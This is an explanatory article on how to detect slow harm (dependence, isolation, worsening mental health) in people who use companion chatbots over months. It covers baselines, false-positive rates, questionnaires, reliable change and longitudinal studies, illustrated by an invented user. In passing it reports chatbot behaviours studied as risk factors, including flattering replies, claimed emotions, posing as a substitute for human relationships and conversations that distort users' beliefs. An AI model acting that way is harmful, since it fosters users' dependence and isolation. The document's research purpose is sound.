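# Detecting slow-building harm to users of companion AI over months of use

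## Why checking one conversation at a time misses slow harm

Companion AI is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker built it for that purpose. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, is a well-known example, but far more people use general assistants this way. In a May 2026 Elon University poll of American adults, 27% of internet users had turned to a chatbot for some social, emotional or personal purpose in the previous six months (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). Of those people, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. The 27% is a broad count that includes people who only wanted to be amused; 20% of the group had gone to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. Young people may use AI this way more often. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*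 (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% had used AI as a companion.

In the Elon poll, 77% of these users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to a chatbot, and 16% said they often or sometimes feel worse. But those answers describe how people feel soon after a conversation. A person can feel better after every conversation in a year and still end the year lonelier. At least half of the relationships in the poll had lasted a year or more.

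Dependence is one of three kinds of slow harm that matter here. It is reliance on the chatbot that the user finds hard to control, or that crowds out other people or the user's own judgement. Heavy use alone is not dependence. Someone who practises Spanish with a chatbot for two hours a day may have no problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly distinguishes healthy engagement from exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) said that confiding in a chatbot made her sad because it seemed to mean that she had nobody else.

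That remark touches on isolation, a lasting fall in a user's contact with other people or sense of connection to them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) concludes that a companion chatbot can add to teenagers' human contact, or replace it when the chatbot is easier to reach than a friend. AI may reduce human contact even when people don't use it for companionship. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 625 ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. Two weeks without AI assistants reduced loneliness and increased time spent with others. Survey results are harder to interpret. Gallup's young companion users were lonelier than the rest, but Gault reports that the researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or AI had made them lonelier.

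Deterioration is a lasting worsening of a user's mental state or daily functioning. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) mentions two reported suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive use of companion AI, but does not claim that the use caused them.

An invented user, Hanne, shows how the three can grow together. She is 29, works in a laboratory, and starts using a general-purpose chatbot for a statistics course. For the first eight weeks she uses it about four times a week, for about 20 minutes each time, and spends every Thursday evening with two friends. In week 9 her partner leaves. She tells the chatbot, which answers kindly and suggests that she call someone. From week 10 to week 16 she talks to it about nine times a week, and roughly once a week she mentions feeling low. She misses a Thursday because of a cold and then stops going.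 From week 17 she talks to it about twelve times a week, half of them after midnight, and she asks it what to say before answering any of her sister's messages. In week 20 she decides to stop using it for seven days but returns on the second day. By week 26 she has been late for work several times.

Hanne's messages and the chatbot's replies are ordinary. The history also has an innocent explanation. People who have just lost a partner often sleep badly and go out less, but most recover, and the chatbot may have comforted her in the meantime. Anyone who builds a monitor has to distinguish ordinary grief from harm by the chatbot, using records that show what she does on Thursdays only if she mentions it.

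### Message, session and person

In the simplest safety check, software reads one message from the user or the chatbot and decides whether it is dangerous. This works for an explicit plan of self-harm, but works badly for the replies that might deepen Hanne's attachment. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, point out that a single affectionate or flattering reply may be harmless while repeated or escalating ones may not, and that the effect depends on the user's circumstances, which software cannot determine from the reply. They therefore do not label any reply harmful. Their detectors look for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour, such as claiming emotions or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, and they treat each detection as a risk factor to add up over time.

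A check on a session, meaning one unbroken stretch of conversation, can use whatever came earlier in that session. A question that looks harmless on its own can be worrying after an hour of despair. Some session checks look only at length. OpenAI, for instance, has added reminders to take a break during long sessions. A rule about length may never apply to Hanne, because her sessions are short and the changes are in how many she has and when they start.

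A user-level check compares one person's sessions over weeks or months. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a step toward this. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations, and ChatGPT uses them when that context might change the meaning of a later request. In the company's internal tests, the share of safe responses across several conversations rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes are meant for acute danger, though, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. They could connect a threat made on Monday with a question on Wednesday, but they don't cover dependence or isolation, and they aren't kept long enough to compare a user's conversations several months apart.

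The measured size of the problem depends on whether one counts users or messages. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Neither figure measures how long attachment lasts. The weekly figure would be the same whether it counted mostly the same people every week or mostly new people whose attachment faded within a week. That difference matters a great deal for slow harm, and only records that follow individuals over time can reveal it.

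### Ten mentions of low mood

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes synchronic risks, which are visible at one point in time, from diachronic risks, which accumulate through continued use or consist in a change in the user. It argues that many of the risks from language models are diachronic, but that safety work has concentrated on synchronic ones.

The central example is a user who raises signs of mental health trouble ten times. Ten mentions in a single conversation may reflect curiosity or someone thinking a subject through, but the same ten mentions across ten weekly sessions may point to a more dangerous pattern. The amount of text is similar in both cases, but the elapsed time is very different.

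Mitchell and colleagues argue that safety evaluation must account for elapsed time and test whether a model can reason about it. Most conversation datasets consist of single sessions, in which the number of turns or the amount of text is a fair stand-in for time. But real users come back after gaps of varying length, and things happen to them in the gaps. Mitchell and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of narrative between the space a story takes to tell and the time that passes inside it (ten pages of a novel can cover an afternoon or a decade). A system that gauges time by the amount of text measures only the first. It cannot distinguish between two users who have written the same amount over different periods, so it may respond wrongly to one of them.

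Developers can accidentally build this confusion into a monitor, for example by joining ten transcripts without dates and asking a language model to judge the result. Mitchell and colleagues cite work from 2023 to 2025 in which language models handled the passage of time poorly even when they had exact time information. Newer models may well do better, but a monitor doesn't need to rely on them for this, because the service can record when each message arrived and calculate how many weeks have passed.

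*Long-term Measurements* is a position paper, and its ten mentions are a thought experiment that involves no real users. The example can also be read the other way. Ten mentions in one night could be a crisis that needs an answer within minutes, while ten weekly mentions could come from someone who has lived with low mood for years, is in treatment, and is no worse than last spring. So elapsed time does not show which user is at greater risk. The example does show that a count means little without dates and without knowing what was usual before. Hanne's weekly mentions start in week 10, after eight weeks with none, and that contrast is better evidence of change than the number ten.

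Mitchell and colleagues add that people's goals shift over months, so a fixed picture of the user goes out of date. Hanne, for example, came for statistics. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports such a shift among 331 people who kept using chatbots between two surveys, with the number who described some kind of companionship rising from 173 to 217. The paper also explains why each long-term effect it lists can't be seen in a single session. Emotional dependence and the displacement of human contact are changes in social habits, which take sustained use to develop. Compulsive use shows up as a rising rate of use, and mental health problems begin and escalate over time. Short tests of the chatbot itself have the same limitation. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulations, such tests overestimated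 how safe the chatbot would remain over 30 days.

### What counts as a right or wrong flag

A baseline is the earlier period, for one person or a population, against which later values are compared. Hanne's own baseline is weeks 1 to 8, when she had about four sessions a week. Her twelve sessions a week might look unremarkable against a population baseline, since plenty of contented people use a chatbot more than that.

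A flag is a monitor's signal that a user may be coming to harm. It is a reason to look more closely, not a diagnosis. Checking whether a flag was right requires a reference outcome, such as a questionnaire or a clinical record. This measure must be independent of the flag because if late-night use both triggers the flag and counts as proof of harm, the monitor will appear perfect. Chat text alone is also a poor measure because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, a user may have a symptom without ever mentioning it.

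In an invented example, a monitor follows 100 people for six months, and a questionnaire at the end shows that 10 of them have come to harm.

| | Coming to harm | Not coming to harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people coming to harm whom the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of people not coming to harm whom it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are coming to harm, here 8 of 17, or 47%. A company could truthfully advertise that its monitor catches 80% of the people coming to harm and wrongly flags only 10% of the others, even though more than half of the flagged cases its staff opened would involve people who were not coming to harm.

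False alarms can outnumber real cases because far more users are fine than harmed, and the problem gets worse as the harm gets rarer. OpenAI compares its own detection problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The table also leaves out when a flag was raised. A flag for Hanne in week 12 and a flag in week 25 each count as one success in the top left cell, though the earlier flag might have spared her three bad months.

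### The order of the work

Building such a monitor, or judging one that somebody else has built, involves seven steps.

1. Choose the harm, and with it the reference outcome. Hanne's lost Thursdays and her low mood call for different questionnaires, and a monitor for "distress" in general would be hard to prove right or wrong.
2. Choose the signals. A signal is a quantity computed from usage records, text, sensors or questionnaires that may change as harm develops, such as the number of sessions that start after midnight.
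3. Detect change. The task is to find a change point, the moment at which the pattern of a series of measurements shifts, without mistaking a busy week before an exam for one.
4. Combine the signals and tie a response to the result. A gentle question from the chatbot does little damage when the flag is wrong. A call to Hanne's sister could do a good deal.
5. Count the errors, at the scale of the real user population and at the real frequency of the harm. In a service with a million users, a false-positive rate of 10% means close to 100,000 people.
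6. Protect privacy. This limits the earlier choices as much as it follows them, because the months of intimate conversation that make a trend visible are also what a user may least want anyone to keep. In the Elon poll 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, and 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations were private.
7. Test the monitor before release and keep testing it afterwards. When a company updates its chatbot, thousands of people may start to use it differently in the same week, and a detector tuned to the old version could flag them all.

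## Deciding what counts as harm and how to confirm it

Suppose a monitor flags a user in week 12 because her sessions have more than doubled. To check the flag, staff need an outcome measure that doesn't come from her usage records. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what result would count as harm, because staff who know about the flag can find a bad month in almost any user's history.

The user's own rating of a conversation is the easiest separate measure to collect, but it is a poor one because people can like a conversation that is bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. More serious candidates are repeated questionnaires, clinical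 records, reports from people who know the user, and expert reading of transcripts.

### What each kind of evidence misses

Questionnaires can measure loneliness directly and on a schedule. A service can send the same questions every month to both flagged and unflagged users, and it must include unflagged users to find out how many cases the monitor missed. The main weakness is missing answers. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that only 981 of 2,539 participants completed, although the researchers paid $100 for completion. An unpaid user who has stopped seeing friends may well stop filling in forms too, and the results would then leave out the people who matter most to the study. Users can also misjudge themselves or hide the truth.

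A clinical record is dated and written by a trained observer who doesn't know about the flag. But it exists only for people who sought care, often long after the trouble began. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, also points out that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, recognises a disorder of chatbot use, so a doctor would more likely record depression or insomnia for someone like Hanne. A clinician can still add context. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who role-played with five virtual lovers, all modelled on one idol, for about two hours a day. His sleep and work suffered, but a log of time spent would not distinguish him from a keen language learner.

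Friends and relatives can notice things that neither the user nor the service reports. Hanne's friends know that she no longer comes on Thursdays. But they may not know about the chatbot, and some users deliberately hide it. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analysed 318 posts by teenagers who used Character.AI. Ten posts mentioned worried family or friends, while 18 mentioned shame or guilt, often along with hiding the use. The most isolated users also have the fewest people who could provide this kind of evidence.

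An expert who reads transcripts sees what the user wrote and how the chatbot replied, but not what the user left out. A monitor that also reads the text can make the same mistakes as the expert. If Hanne has been late for work but never mentions it, both may conclude that she is fine.

Monthly questionnaires are probably the best main measure of harm to check most monitors against. Clinical interviews with a sample of flagged and unflagged users would show how far to trust the questionnaires.

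### The main questionnaires

Fang and colleagues used four questionnaires to measure isolation and dependence. They measured loneliness with the ULS-8, an eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Respondents rate how often statements apply to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). One statement is about feeling left out. Another, about being able to find companionship when one wants it, is reverse-scored.

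The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) measures contact and support. It has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends, including how many of them the respondent sees or hears from at least once a month. Each answer is scored from 0 for nobody to 5 for nine or more, giving a total between 0 and 30. Researchers commonly treat a total below 12 as a sign of possible isolation. The categories are coarse. If Hanne's two friends still text her once a month, her answer to the question about monthly contact stays the same after she stops going on Thursdays, so her loneliness score might rise long before her Lubben score falls.

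To measure emotional dependence, Fang and colleagues took the "craving" items from the Affective Dependence Scale, which concerns dependence on other people, and reworded them to refer to a chatbot. The reworded items cover distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot. The rewording is sensible, but evidence that the original items measure dependence on people doesn't establish that the new ones measure dependence on chatbots.

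The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) has 11 statements about preoccupation, loss of control and impaired daily life. Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5, for a total of 11 to 55. Its developers tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults, according to Vasiliu. *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* quotes an item from a similar six-item scale, "I felt an urge to use GAI [generative AI] more and more." A healthy student with a deadline could agree with that. A rise in the total could come from enthusiasm or from neglected work, so a builder should keep the answers to individual items.

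The trial's starting scores, which Fang and colleagues give as averages per item, show how differently the four scales behave:

| Questionnaire | Measures | Range | Average at first measurement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULS-8 | Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| LSNS-6 | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | 0.92 |
| Reworded craving items | Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | 0.73 |
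| PCUS | Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | 0.35 |

Loneliness scores were near the middle of their range, so they could rise or fall. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence and problematic use after participants had spent a week with the chatbot, so that the scores would reflect some use. Even then, most participants scored close to the minimum on both, which left little room for them to fall. A service that starts measuring long-standing users may instead record a "baseline" that already includes months of dependence.

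A scale's name is a poor guide to what it measures, so anyone choosing a reference outcome should read the scale's items. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found frequent mismatches between what researchers defined and what they measured. Some studies treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others distinguished between them.

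### Telling real change from measurement error

If a user scores 42 on a loneliness questionnaire one month and 49 the next, she may be lonelier, or she may have answered the second time after a bad night. The reliable change index, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax popularised in 1991, compares the change in a person's score with the change that measurement error alone would produce.

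It needs two facts about the questionnaire. One is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary between people. The other is the reliability, the share of that variation that comes from real differences between people and not from error. Take a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9:

- The standard error of one score is 10 × √(1 − 0.9), or about 3.2 points.
- A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the standard error of a difference is 3.2 × √2, or about 4.5 points.
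- The index is the observed change divided by 4.5. If nothing has really changed, it stays between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.
- A change must therefore exceed 1.96 × 4.5, or about 8.8 points, to count as reliable.

Hanne's 7 points fall short. She may still be lonelier, but this questionnaire can't show it from two scores.

The reliability figure should come from people who answered twice, with about the same interval as between the monitor's measurements, during a period when little was likely to change. Publications often give internal consistency instead, which measures how well the items agree on a single day. It leaves out the variation between good and bad days, so using it can make the threshold too low.

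With the trial's standard deviation of 0.77 for loneliness and an assumed reliability of 0.8, a person's score would have to change by about 0.95 on a scale from 1 to 4 to count as a reliable change. That is an average of nearly one full step per item. Fang and colleagues could detect average differences of a few hundredths of a point because they had 981 participants, but a difference that small would be undetectable in one person.

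The formula also assumes that error is the same size for everyone. This is doubtful for the PCUS, where the standard deviation is small mostly because many people had very low scores. People who already score high may vary more from month to month. If so, too many of their swings would exceed a threshold based on the whole group and be mistaken for real change.

### Defining a harm event

A single reliable change is weak evidence of lasting harm. About one in 40 people whose true state hasn't changed will appear to worsen by more than 8.8 points, and someone who really has got worse may recover within weeks. A harm event can therefore be defined as *a worsening of more than 8.8 points from baseline at two consecutive monthly measurements*. The event dates from the earlier measurement.

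Suppose Hanne answers every four weeks and scores 42 in week 8, 49 in week 12, 53 in week 16 and 54 in week 20. Her last three scores are 7, 11 and 12 points above baseline. The event starts in week 16, and the week 20 score confirms it. A flag in week 12 would have come four weeks before the event started, and a flag in week 25 would have come nine weeks after.

Requiring two measurements reduces false events, but both comparisons use the same baseline score, and if that score happened to be too low, both changes look too large. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed errors, chance produces a false event in about one unchanged person in 200 for any given pair of consecutive months, compared with about one in 1,600 if the comparisons were independent. Six monthly follow-ups contain five such pairs. Averaging two baseline scores reduces false events further and lowers the threshold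 for a reliable change from 8.8 to about 7.6 points.

The stricter rule also misses more real cases. A person who truly worsens by exactly 8.8 points has an even chance of crossing the threshold at one measurement, but only a one-in-three chance of crossing it twice in a row. A team that cares most about catching moderate harm might use a more reliable questionnaire, or measure more often and average the results, rather than loosen the rule.

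The size and persistence of a change aren't enough to show that it matters. A user whose loneliness rises from 1.0 to 2.0 on the ULS-8 has probably changed, but is still less lonely than the average participant in the trial. The definition of harm could also require a minimum final score or a concrete loss, such as missed work. It also needs a rule for missing answers. If Hanne skips a month, the team should record her state as unknown rather than assume she recovered.

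A harm event confirms that a flagged user was getting worse, but it also doesn't identify the cause. Hanne might have had the same scores after her breakup even if she hadn't used a chatbot. Showing that the chatbot caused the decline would require comparing users with similar people who used it less or differently.

### Rating reliance from transcripts

Sharma and colleagues show that transcripts can be reviewed at large scale. They sampled about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded those with little bearing on the study, such as routine technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these on several scales, including one for reliance and dependency. Anthropic published the approximate frequencies in its summary of the study.

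| Level | Evidence in the conversation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user treats the chatbot as one resource among many and functions normally without it | Nearly all conversations |
| Mild | The user checks with it habitually or feels uneasy without it, but copes | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | The user has difficulty functioning without it and takes many problems to it | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | The user cannot function without it, and other support has collapsed | 1 in 2,500 |

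The instructions to the model include the sentence "Extensive use does not equal dependency". Long conversations, frequent sessions and intimate disclosures are not evidence of dependency. The test is what happens when the chatbot is unavailable. In one example of moderate dependency, a user comes back three times in a day about a conflict with a boss, after trying journaling and talking to a partner. In an example of severe dependency, the user has to resist opening the app to decide what to have for lunch.

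To check how well such ratings match human judgement, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. The model chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because on a four-level scale a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. A monitor of slow harm needs to detect the step from mild to moderate, which agreement within one level ignores. The small screening model also wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full method would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, so the published frequencies are probably somewhat low.

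The larger limitation is that the model rated each conversation separately. One in 2,500 of 1.5 million is about 600 severe conversations, which could belong to 600 people or to a few dozen who came back every day. Some of the illustrations describe behaviour over months, such as a user who discusses one relationship in 15 to 20 conversations. A model with a single transcript can recognise that pattern only if the user mentions it. It would probably rate Hanne's conversations "none" or "mild" on most nights. The best evidence of harm in her case is the week-long break that she abandoned on the second day, and she may never have told the chatbot about it. A monthly questionnaire could include a question about how she manages without the chatbot.

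### The dispute over addiction

Some researchers describe dependence on chatbots as a behavioural addiction, comparable to gambling disorder. They often use the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of addiction, which *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) summarises. The behaviour dominates the person's thoughts (salience), and the person uses it to change their mood (mood modification) and needs more of it for the same effect (tolerance). Stopping causes negative emotions (withdrawal), the behaviour interferes with other activities (conflict), and attempts to cut down fail (relapse).

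Namvarpour and colleagues looked for these components in teenagers' own accounts. They searched the Character.AI forum on Reddit for posts with words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit". They used a language model to pick out posts by people aged 13 to 17 and checked the results by hand. One researcher coded the final 318 posts after discussing the categories with the team. All six components appeared. In 60 posts teenagers were frustrated with their own use, in 40 they put Character.AI above everything else, and in 15 they described quitting and coming back. One teenager had skipped classes to use it. Namvarpour argues in Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* that this "is more than just frequent or enthusiastic use".

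That seems right for many of these teenagers, since people who skip classes and beg strangers for help with quitting are more than keen users. But the study can't show how common such cases are, because the researchers searched for posts that already used the vocabulary of addiction. It can't test the addiction model either, since the coder set out to sort posts into the model's categories. Some of the categories are also broad. The largest group under "withdrawal", with 22 posts, consisted of teenagers upset or frustrated by changes to the site, while only 5 posts described lingering thoughts about the site after quitting. Namvarpour and colleagues prefer the word "overreliance" and acknowledge the view that high engagement is harmless unless it causes distress or impairment.

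Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected more accounts of this kind from two Reddit communities, one devoted to chatbot addiction. They assigned 153 posts to a theme covering relapse, recovery and support. These posts make it harder to dismiss the teenagers as a few odd cases, but again no clinician examined the people who wrote them.

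Vasiliu is more reluctant to speak of addiction. He reserves the word for a severe and persistent pattern with loss of control, tolerance, withdrawal and continued use despite bad consequences. He uses "dependence" for a milder state, in which people rely on a chatbot and feel they need it but may still be in control. In his view, the existing evidence is mostly from single points in time and lacks clinical confirmation, and compulsive use may be a symptom of earlier depression or anxiety. Dagnino and colleagues also found mostly one-off surveys. The choice of definition greatly affects the numbers. Vasiliu cites a survey that found addictive patterns in 32.7% of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates, while Anthropic's figure is 1 in 2,500 conversations. Counting people rather than conversations probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

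Hanne's case shows why the components alone won't persuade a sceptic. She uses the chatbot to feel better, but judging by the Elon poll, so do most people who use companion AI. Her sessions tripled, which might be a sign of tolerance, or she might just have more to be sad about.

The two sides differ mainly in how much proof they want. Namvarpour and colleagues think consistent first-person accounts of failed attempts to stop are enough to justify changing the product now, and they propose surveying and interviewing a wider range of users next. A sceptic applying Vasiliu's standard would want researchers to follow the same people over time, and clinicians to confirm that users lost control, that their daily lives suffered, and that an earlier disorder doesn't explain both. Gaming disorder is a precedent. Its ICD-11 criteria require impaired control over gaming, growing priority given to gaming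 over other activities, and continued gaming despite harm. The pattern must also cause significant impairment and normally last at least 12 months.

A monitor that waited 12 months would be of little use to Hanne. But its builders can define a dependence event using the two requirements that matter to both sides: a failed attempt to cut down and a specific loss at work, in study or in a relationship. The user would have to report both in two consecutive months. Hanne's twelve sessions a week would not count, but her broken week and late mornings would if she reported both again a month later.

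## What long-term studies show about how users change

Few studies have followed the same chatbot users over time, and most of those lasted only weeks. The largest experiment among them is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Anyone monitoring companion AI users could use its questionnaires for loneliness and dependence.

### A few minutes a day

Fang and colleagues gave each participant a ChatGPT account to use for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned people to use text, a distant and professional voice, or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to receive a daily personal prompt (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), a daily practical prompt (such as learning to budget), or no prompt. These combinations made nine groups of about 109 people, and the 981 who finished exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

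*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025, revised version) found that the assigned conditions made no significant difference to loneliness, contact with other people, dependence or problematic use. An earlier account, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reported less loneliness and dependence with voice than with text, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. But participants chose how long to chat, so that adjustment brings back some of the self-selection that random assignment was meant to remove.

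Heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. Most participants stayed close to the required 140 minutes in total, while a few went far beyond it. When Phang and colleagues split the participants into tenths by total time, the heaviest users had lost contact with other people and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The study had not assigned them to heavy use, so people who were already heading for trouble may have talked to the chatbot more. Fang was wary of readers concluding that more use necessarily does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

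On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but had less human contact. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without it. Still, the result is a reason not to merge loneliness and contact into one isolation score, which would show no change for someone who sees fewer people and feels fine about it.

A smaller trial did include people who didn't use a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes 183 people who either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but participants who saw it as more human reported more impact on their relationships with family and friends. They also tended to want more social connection, so here too the people who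 reported the most change differed from the others.

Most new light users should therefore show no measurable harm in their first month, and a monitor that flags a large share of them is probably wrong. The trials are less informative about someone like Hanne, who talks to a chatbot after midnight because she wants to. Participants were assigned only ten minutes a day, and those who would have chosen far more or none at all got much the same instructions.

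### Three months of heavy use

Phang and colleagues also followed people who had chosen to use ChatGPT heavily. Each had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of its Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day in late 2024. About 6,000 of them held most of their conversations in English. Automatic classifiers marked each voice conversation for emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support.

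For each user with at least 14 days of use, roughly half of the group, the researchers calculated the daily share of conversations that contained each cue and fitted a straight line through those shares. Most lines were flat or sloped down, but a small number of users showed a clear rise. For most cues, the typical user produced the cue in less than 1% of conversations or never, while a few people produced it in more than half.

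Even heavy users usually show no trend. But the method measures the share of sessions on a topic, so it could have missed some real changes. Suppose a user has four sessions a week, one of them about her feelings, and later has twelve a week, three of them about her feelings. The share is 25% both times, so the method shows no change even though she talks about her feelings three times as often. A monitor should track counts as well as shares.

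Selecting people for an exceptionally heavy day of use also complicates the results, because lighter days are likely to follow whatever the chatbot does. If people also talk more emotionally on heavy days, some of the downward slopes reflect only a return to normal. A monitor that started its baseline at a user's peak would have the same problem and might classify a return to ordinary use as recovery.

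Phang and colleagues couldn't say why emotional use had risen in the small group, because OpenAI knew too little about what else was happening in these people's lives.

### When loneliness and use drive each other

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) repeatedly surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months to find out whether social use of chatbots predicts later loneliness, and whether loneliness predicts later use. The surveys were four months apart, and the share of participants who used chatbots socially stayed between 26% and 30%, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The population as a whole would therefore have looked stable.

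Folk and Dunn's results depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted a later increase in chatbot use, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The first result is less reliable because a single question is a noisy measure. But the broader measure was more stable, so it might be slow to show a real decline.

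Mistaking an effect for its cause in this way is called reverse causation. A builder who sees use and loneliness rise together may conclude that the chatbot is isolating people, when they turned to it because they were lonely. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants who were lonelier at the start went on to have more emotional conversations, which is some evidence for that order. A separate event, such as a breakup, can also increase both loneliness and chatbot use. PsyPost reports that life events did not predict chatbot use in Folk and Dunn's data, but surveys four months apart could easily miss a few weeks of heavy use after a bad event.

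The two directions can also operate together, and then the usage curve is very hard to read. In an invented example, a breakup makes someone lonelier by one unit, and both loneliness and chatbot use are measured as distances from that person's normal level. Each month the two change as follows:

- Loneliness next month = 0.7 × loneliness now + *b* × use now
- Use next month = 0.7 × use now + 0.4 × loneliness now

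The 0.7 means that 30% of any disturbance fades each month, and the 0.4 means that lonely people turn to the chatbot. The number *b* is the chatbot's own effect on loneliness. It is 0 if the chatbot is harmless and 0.1 if it makes this user somewhat lonelier.

| Months after the breakup | Use if *b* = 0 | Use if *b* = 0.1 | Loneliness if *b* = 0 | Loneliness if *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
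| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

For the first three months, the two usage curves are almost identical, too close to tell apart in real data. By month six, the person with the harmful chatbot is more than twice as lonely as the other. If *b* were 0.25, loneliness would fall to a little over half its original level and then slowly climb again.

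Rising use is still worth following up, because it can be a sign that someone has become lonely, even if the chatbot didn't cause the loneliness. But it is a poor reason to restrict the chatbot. A restriction might help users the chatbot is harming, but it would deprive others of a comfort during a bad month.

Repeated questionnaires are more informative, because the two cases differ mainly in how well the person recovers. Hanne's loneliness scores of 49, 53 and 54 were still rising more than two months after her breakup, which would worry anyone who expected ordinary grief to fade. Monthly questionnaires can also show whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first, which surveys four months apart may miss. Even that order doesn't prove that one caused the other, because someone whose relationship is failing may start confiding in a chatbot weeks before the breakup that makes them lonely.

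The experiments differ on the size of *b* and even on whether it is positive. In the trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, two weeks without AI assistants reduced loneliness, which suggests that ordinary use had been adding to it. But PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which users of the companion app Replika were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months. The effect may well differ between products and people, so a monitor shouldn't assume one value for everybody.

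### What people use it for

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to spend at least ten minutes a day on social and emotional conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi. Another 60 kept using the internet and AI as usual. Both groups answered six surveys over five weeks in the summer of 2024. In the first group, agreement with a statement about feeling attached to the AI rose by 33 percentage points, and the AI's perceived empathy rose by 26.

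Neither group showed a measurable rise in dependence, however. A user can evidently grow fond of a chatbot within weeks without finding it hard to control their use, and a monitor that treats affection as dependence will flag many such people. The absence of a rise is limited evidence, though, because Chandra and colleagues planned the study to detect medium-sized differences between the groups and could have missed a small one. They also reminded participants that the researchers could read their conversations, which probably discouraged some of the more intimate ones.

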